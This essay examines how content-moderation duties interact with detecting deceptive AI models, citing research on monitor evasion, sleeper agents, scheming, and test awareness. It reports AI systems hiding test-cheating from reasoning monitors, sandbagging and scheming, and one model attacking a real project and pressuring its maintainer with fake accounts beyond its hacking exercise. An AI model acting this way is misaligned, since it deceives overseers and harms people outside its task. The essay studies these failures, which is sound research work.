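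The good evidence that moderation work helps detect deception comes mostly from work that companies chose to do on weapons and hacking, where they wanted to stop determined attackers and had researchers who could study activations. A legal duty to moderate content could have the same benefit if it led a company to build its own probes, keep detailed logs and let deception researchers use both. A company might satisfy California's SB 243 by buying a text filter for self-harm from an outside supplier, but that would not help anyone find deception.

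## How moderation work can make deception harder to detect

The classifiers, probes and logs that moderation engineers build can help catch a deceptive model, but only if the model hasn't learned to evade them. It can learn to evade a detector if the company uses the detector's results to train it. Content moderation gives companies a constant reason to do this, because training a model until the classifier stops flagging its answers is an obvious way to reduce forbidden ones. The experiments on how training can hide a fault mostly involve coding tasks, faults that researchers planted, and fictional dilemmas, so applying their findings to rules on weapons or self-harm takes some extrapolation.

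### Two ways to pass a check

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a coding model can either solve a problem honestly or cheat by rewriting the tests, while a monitor reads its reasoning and reports any cheating it notices to the training program. On average, cheating then scores

R − d × P

where R is the reward for passing the tests, d is the probability that the monitor notices the cheating, and P is the penalty. In an invented example, R and P are both 1, and honest attempts score 0.6 on average because some of them fail. If the monitor notices 90 percent of the cheating, cheating scores only 0.1, and training makes the model more honest.

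But the model words its reasoning differently on each attempt. If the monitor detects only 10 percent of the cheating when the reasoning is bland, that cheating scores 0.9 on average and beats honest work. Training will then make it more common, even though the model never planned to fool anyone. This can only happen if the model sometimes cheats with bland reasoning during training and is rewarded for it, so a good monitor and easy problems make it less likely.

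The same calculation applies to a chatbot that is rewarded for pleasing users and penalised for giving forbidden advice. It could stop giving the advice or phrase it in words the classifier doesn't recognise. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others, as an expected result of training models to trade off competing objectives. A content rule adds another objective, which may matter little if the rule is absolute, but more if the model has to weigh it against helpfulness in every conversation.

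If a filter only blocks answers and its verdicts aren't used in training, the model isn't rewarded for disguising a bad answer. The risk of training a model to hide bad answers therefore depends on how a company complies with the law. California's SB 243 allows a filter outside the model, but China's Interim Measures come closer to requiring training on the filter's verdicts, because they make companies correct the model itself.

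In practice, a filter can influence training even if its outputs are never used directly as a training signal. Engineers who see the filter raise thousands of alarms will probably change the training data, train the next model and check whether it triggers fewer alarms. If they repeat this often enough, they may select a model that avoids alarms.

### When the reasoning has to look clean

The pressure does the most damage when it reaches the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text is so useful because developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that would lose points in an answer, such as an intention to cheat.

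That changes if a company trains the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or to keep offensive content out of it. Korbak and colleagues warn that the text might then become a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision, citing 2025 work by Bowen Baker of OpenAI and others. They don't oppose all such training, because it might also teach models to reason more safely. They think a developer could reasonably accept slightly less revealing reasoning in exchange for much better behaviour.

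A company can also put training pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. If raters can see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings, which the company may then use to train the model. A rater who marks down a good answer because of an ugly remark before it is grading the reasoning, even if the instructions mention only answers.

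Content duties would matter most at companies that show users the full chain of thought. A court is unlikely to excuse self-harm instructions because they appeared in the reasoning instead of the answer. Korbak and colleagues expect that showing users the reasoning could put companies under strong pressure to make it look safe and to avoid ordinary legal and reputational trouble. But users who can read it may also report faults that the company missed, and the paper does not recommend for or against showing it. Companies could show users a filtered summary and keep the unaltered original for investigators.

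Today's models can do only a limited amount of reasoning before they have to write down an intermediate result, so they need the chain of thought for hard enough problems. A complicated plan for sabotage would probably leave traces there. But deciding to misreport one test result takes little reasoning, so a model could easily make that decision without writing anything down.

### A model that learned to hide its cheating

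Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, created a model with this fault in order to repair it. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write short Python programs that passed a set of visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. A second set of tests, hidden from the model, checked whether the programs worked. The researchers picked a version from this training that often failed the hidden tests and wrote reasoning that concealed the failure. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4 percent of its cheating.

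Their remedy uses no monitor, so the model gets no information about what a monitor looks for. Instead it rewards reasoning that helps predict the answer. The model produces several chains of thought for the same question, and the program checks how likely each answer would have been after each of them. For an answer one token long, the reward is

ln (p_own / p_average)

where p_own is the answer's probability after the reasoning that led to it, and p_average is its average probability after all the chains of thought for that question. Suppose there are four, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is

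ln (0.8 / 0.35) = 0.83

If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is ln 1, or zero, so bland reasoning that could precede any answer is not rewarded.

A model might earn this reward by inventing a private code in which an innocent-looking phrase reliably precedes a cheating answer. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues added a penalty for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning.

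| Version of the model | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Rewarding the model for longer reasoning alone raised the catch rate only to 3.9 percent, so the improvement didn't come from length. The version with the penalty also wrote the most programs that really worked, so some of the improvement may come from the model cheating less rather than admitting it more often.

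The experiment shows that training can produce a model that cheats and hides it, and that later training can undo part of the damage, though the monitor still missed 62.6 percent of the cheating afterward. It doesn't show how often training produces such a model by accident. The researchers trained the model to evade the monitor and then chose a version that did it well, whereas a company would be trying to avoid that result.

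Efforts to save money can also make a model's reasoning less informative. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was on a set of difficult science questions, and the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after the training. A company with no content rules would still have a reason to shorten its models' reasoning, because shorter reasoning uses less computing power. This makes it harder to blame moderation when a new model's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

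### Faults that survive safety training

An earlier experiment raised the possibility that safety training could hide a fault instead of removing it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and others trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular, sometimes innocuous, trigger appeared in the prompt and then did something harmful. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger and passed its tests more reliably.

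Moderation engineers do something similar when they collect prompts that get past a chatbot's rules, train the model to refuse them and test it again. That usually makes sense, because they want to stop the forbidden answers. It could go wrong if a forbidden answer was a symptom of something else. A model might learn to refuse all the prompts in the collection and still answer a rare one that nobody had thought of.

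But Hubinger and his colleagues deliberately trained the fault into their models, so their study isn't evidence that safety training creates hidden aims. It shows that a company can't assume a hidden aim is gone just because the model now passes its tests. The models were also much weaker than today's, and companies have since changed how they train them.

One precaution is to use several checks, but this helps only if they fail in different cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, who also cite the sleeper-agent result, make the point with simple probabilities. If two checks each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors are unrelated, together they miss

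0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1 percent. If they miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing, and together they still miss 10 percent. Dung and Mai examined seven methods of making models safe and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses overlap.

Training a model against a check is likely to make the overlap worse. The faults that remain will mostly be ones the check misses, and a second check built from the same labelled examples will probably miss many of them too. A company that wants to use a classifier in training should also keep a different kind of detector that it never trains against, such as a probe whose labels came from another source.

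### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train covert behaviour out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model a set of written rules and trains it to reason about them before it acts. They tested for covert behaviour such as lying, sabotaging useful work and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent and o4-mini's from 8.7 to 0.3 percent. Training had targeted only one kind of covert action, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to pass a particular test.

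Both models also became more likely to remark that someone might be testing them. The share rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers showed that this awareness reduced scheming. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the models behaving better when they suspect a test.

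The awareness that the models put into words can't explain much of it, though. Suppose o3 never acted covertly when it said that it was being tested, and that training changed nothing except how often it said so. Its rate of covert actions would then have fallen only to

13.0 × (1 − 0.045) / (1 − 0.023) = 12.7 percent

which is nowhere near 0.4. Either the training really did make the model less inclined to act covertly, or the model recognised many more tests than it mentioned. The published rates can't distinguish these possibilities, because both would produce a model that behaves well in tests and seldom says why.

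Apollo Research argues that researchers need to know why a behaviour disappeared, as well as that it did. It wants training against scheming to work in situations very different from the training examples, whether or not the model knows it is being tested, and on a model that already has a bad goal. A content rule rarely has to meet the last condition, since a chatbot that gives weapons advice usually does so because someone asked.

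Training a model to be more capable can also produce this awareness. OpenAI saw much more of it in an experimental run that trained a model for capability without any safety training. Models would probably keep getting better at recognising tests even if companies dropped every content rule.

### Training on the test

The clearest evidence that a good safety score can hide a wider fault comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 percent of runs.

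The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and explained why it was holding back, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this training text, it fell to about 1 percent.

But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, may illustrate the problem. It had trained on examples like these and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such examples.

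Training worked better with examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. These examples had little in common with the dilemmas test, in which the model acts on its own with tools. They still lowered the rate as far as the best of the earlier training had, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the examples worked because they taught the model how to reason about such choices, not only which choice to make. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

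A company that has to meet a content duty could easily train its chatbot on the test. Chinese companies write their own test questions, so they know almost exactly what to train for. This may be harmless for a narrow rule. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for problems such as a single trick that gets past a model's rules, and it is presumably also sensible for a rule that the chatbot must give a crisis line's number. It becomes a problem when a company takes a high score on the trained questions as evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour, as BP did with its injury rates.

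The same paper contains evidence in favour of moderation training. Anthropic already trained its models to refuse harmful requests, almost always in ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues kept the harmful requests but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied instructions. When the training included these modified examples, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage dilemmas. So training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests can make it behave better as an agent, provided the training is varied enough.

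The team thinks Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because its safety training covered chats but not work with tools, so in an unfamiliar situation it relied on what it had learned from stories about AI. Good results in chats did not reveal this fault, though moderation training had not caused it. The team experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and it doesn't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking in a training program that encourages it.

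### Right answers and wrong actions

An incident in July 2026 showed how little a model's answers may reveal about its actions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network, and the model also had access to the real internet. AISI (2026) reports that the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

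Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools, so the model could not reach anyone. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or stopped and questioned it. When questioned after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when allowed to carry on, it still attacked every time, even after 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

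Content tests consist mostly of questions. An examiner who asked Mythos 5 about this attack would have got the right answer but learned nothing about what the model would do halfway through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult assignments. Testing this would require details of the training that AISI didn't have.

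The model's reasoning was also misleading. It often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and its errors always favoured continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect it arose because training favoured finishing the task. Such reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model is not trying to hide anything. Anthropic examined a similar incident of its own and found that its monitor would probably not have flagged it, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify its actions.

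AISI's account does not suggest that content rules produced this behaviour. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally guard against hacking. In ordinary use, such a filter might have blocked the attack regardless of the model's reasoning, which is a good reason to have filters that don't rely on the model's honesty.

Later Claude models did much better. In 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind, Mythos 5 tried to carry out an attack in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. They studied only hacking exercises, and most of what they know about the models' motives comes from the models' own words.

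### An experiment on moderation itself

Only one of these experiments, Anthropic's refusal training, trained a model on something close to ordinary moderation, and that training reduced misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn about removing offensive content from a model's reasoning, but they did not test this. The evidence for harm comes from a model that cheated at programming, triggers that researchers had planted, and agents in invented dilemmas.

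How far these results apply to moderation depends on the method a company uses. If a company penalises a model whenever a classifier flags its reasoning, it is doing much the same as Anwar and colleagues did, and what the classifier screens for probably makes little difference. If it scores only the model's answers, the risk to the reasoning is indirect, and nobody has measured it for content rules. The results give no reason to worry about a filter whose verdicts aren't used in training.

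Even if content rules make deception harder to detect, they would be one influence among many. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises an AISI report that drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to check what models are doing. According to the report, the chain of thought is the most informative signal currently available and is under significant pressure. Taylor's personal view is that the main problem is models becoming more capable, including at evading their overseers.

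Researchers could test the effect of moderation by planting the same hidden goal in three copies of a model. They would train the first until a content classifier passed both its reasoning and its answers, train the second on its answers alone, and put a filter on the third instead of training it. Investigators who didn't know which copy was which would then look for the goal. If they found it equally often in all three, there would be much less reason to worry that content rules make deception harder to detect. If they found it less often in the first copy, legislators would have a reason to apply content rules only to what users see, so that companies would not have to train the reasoning to comply.
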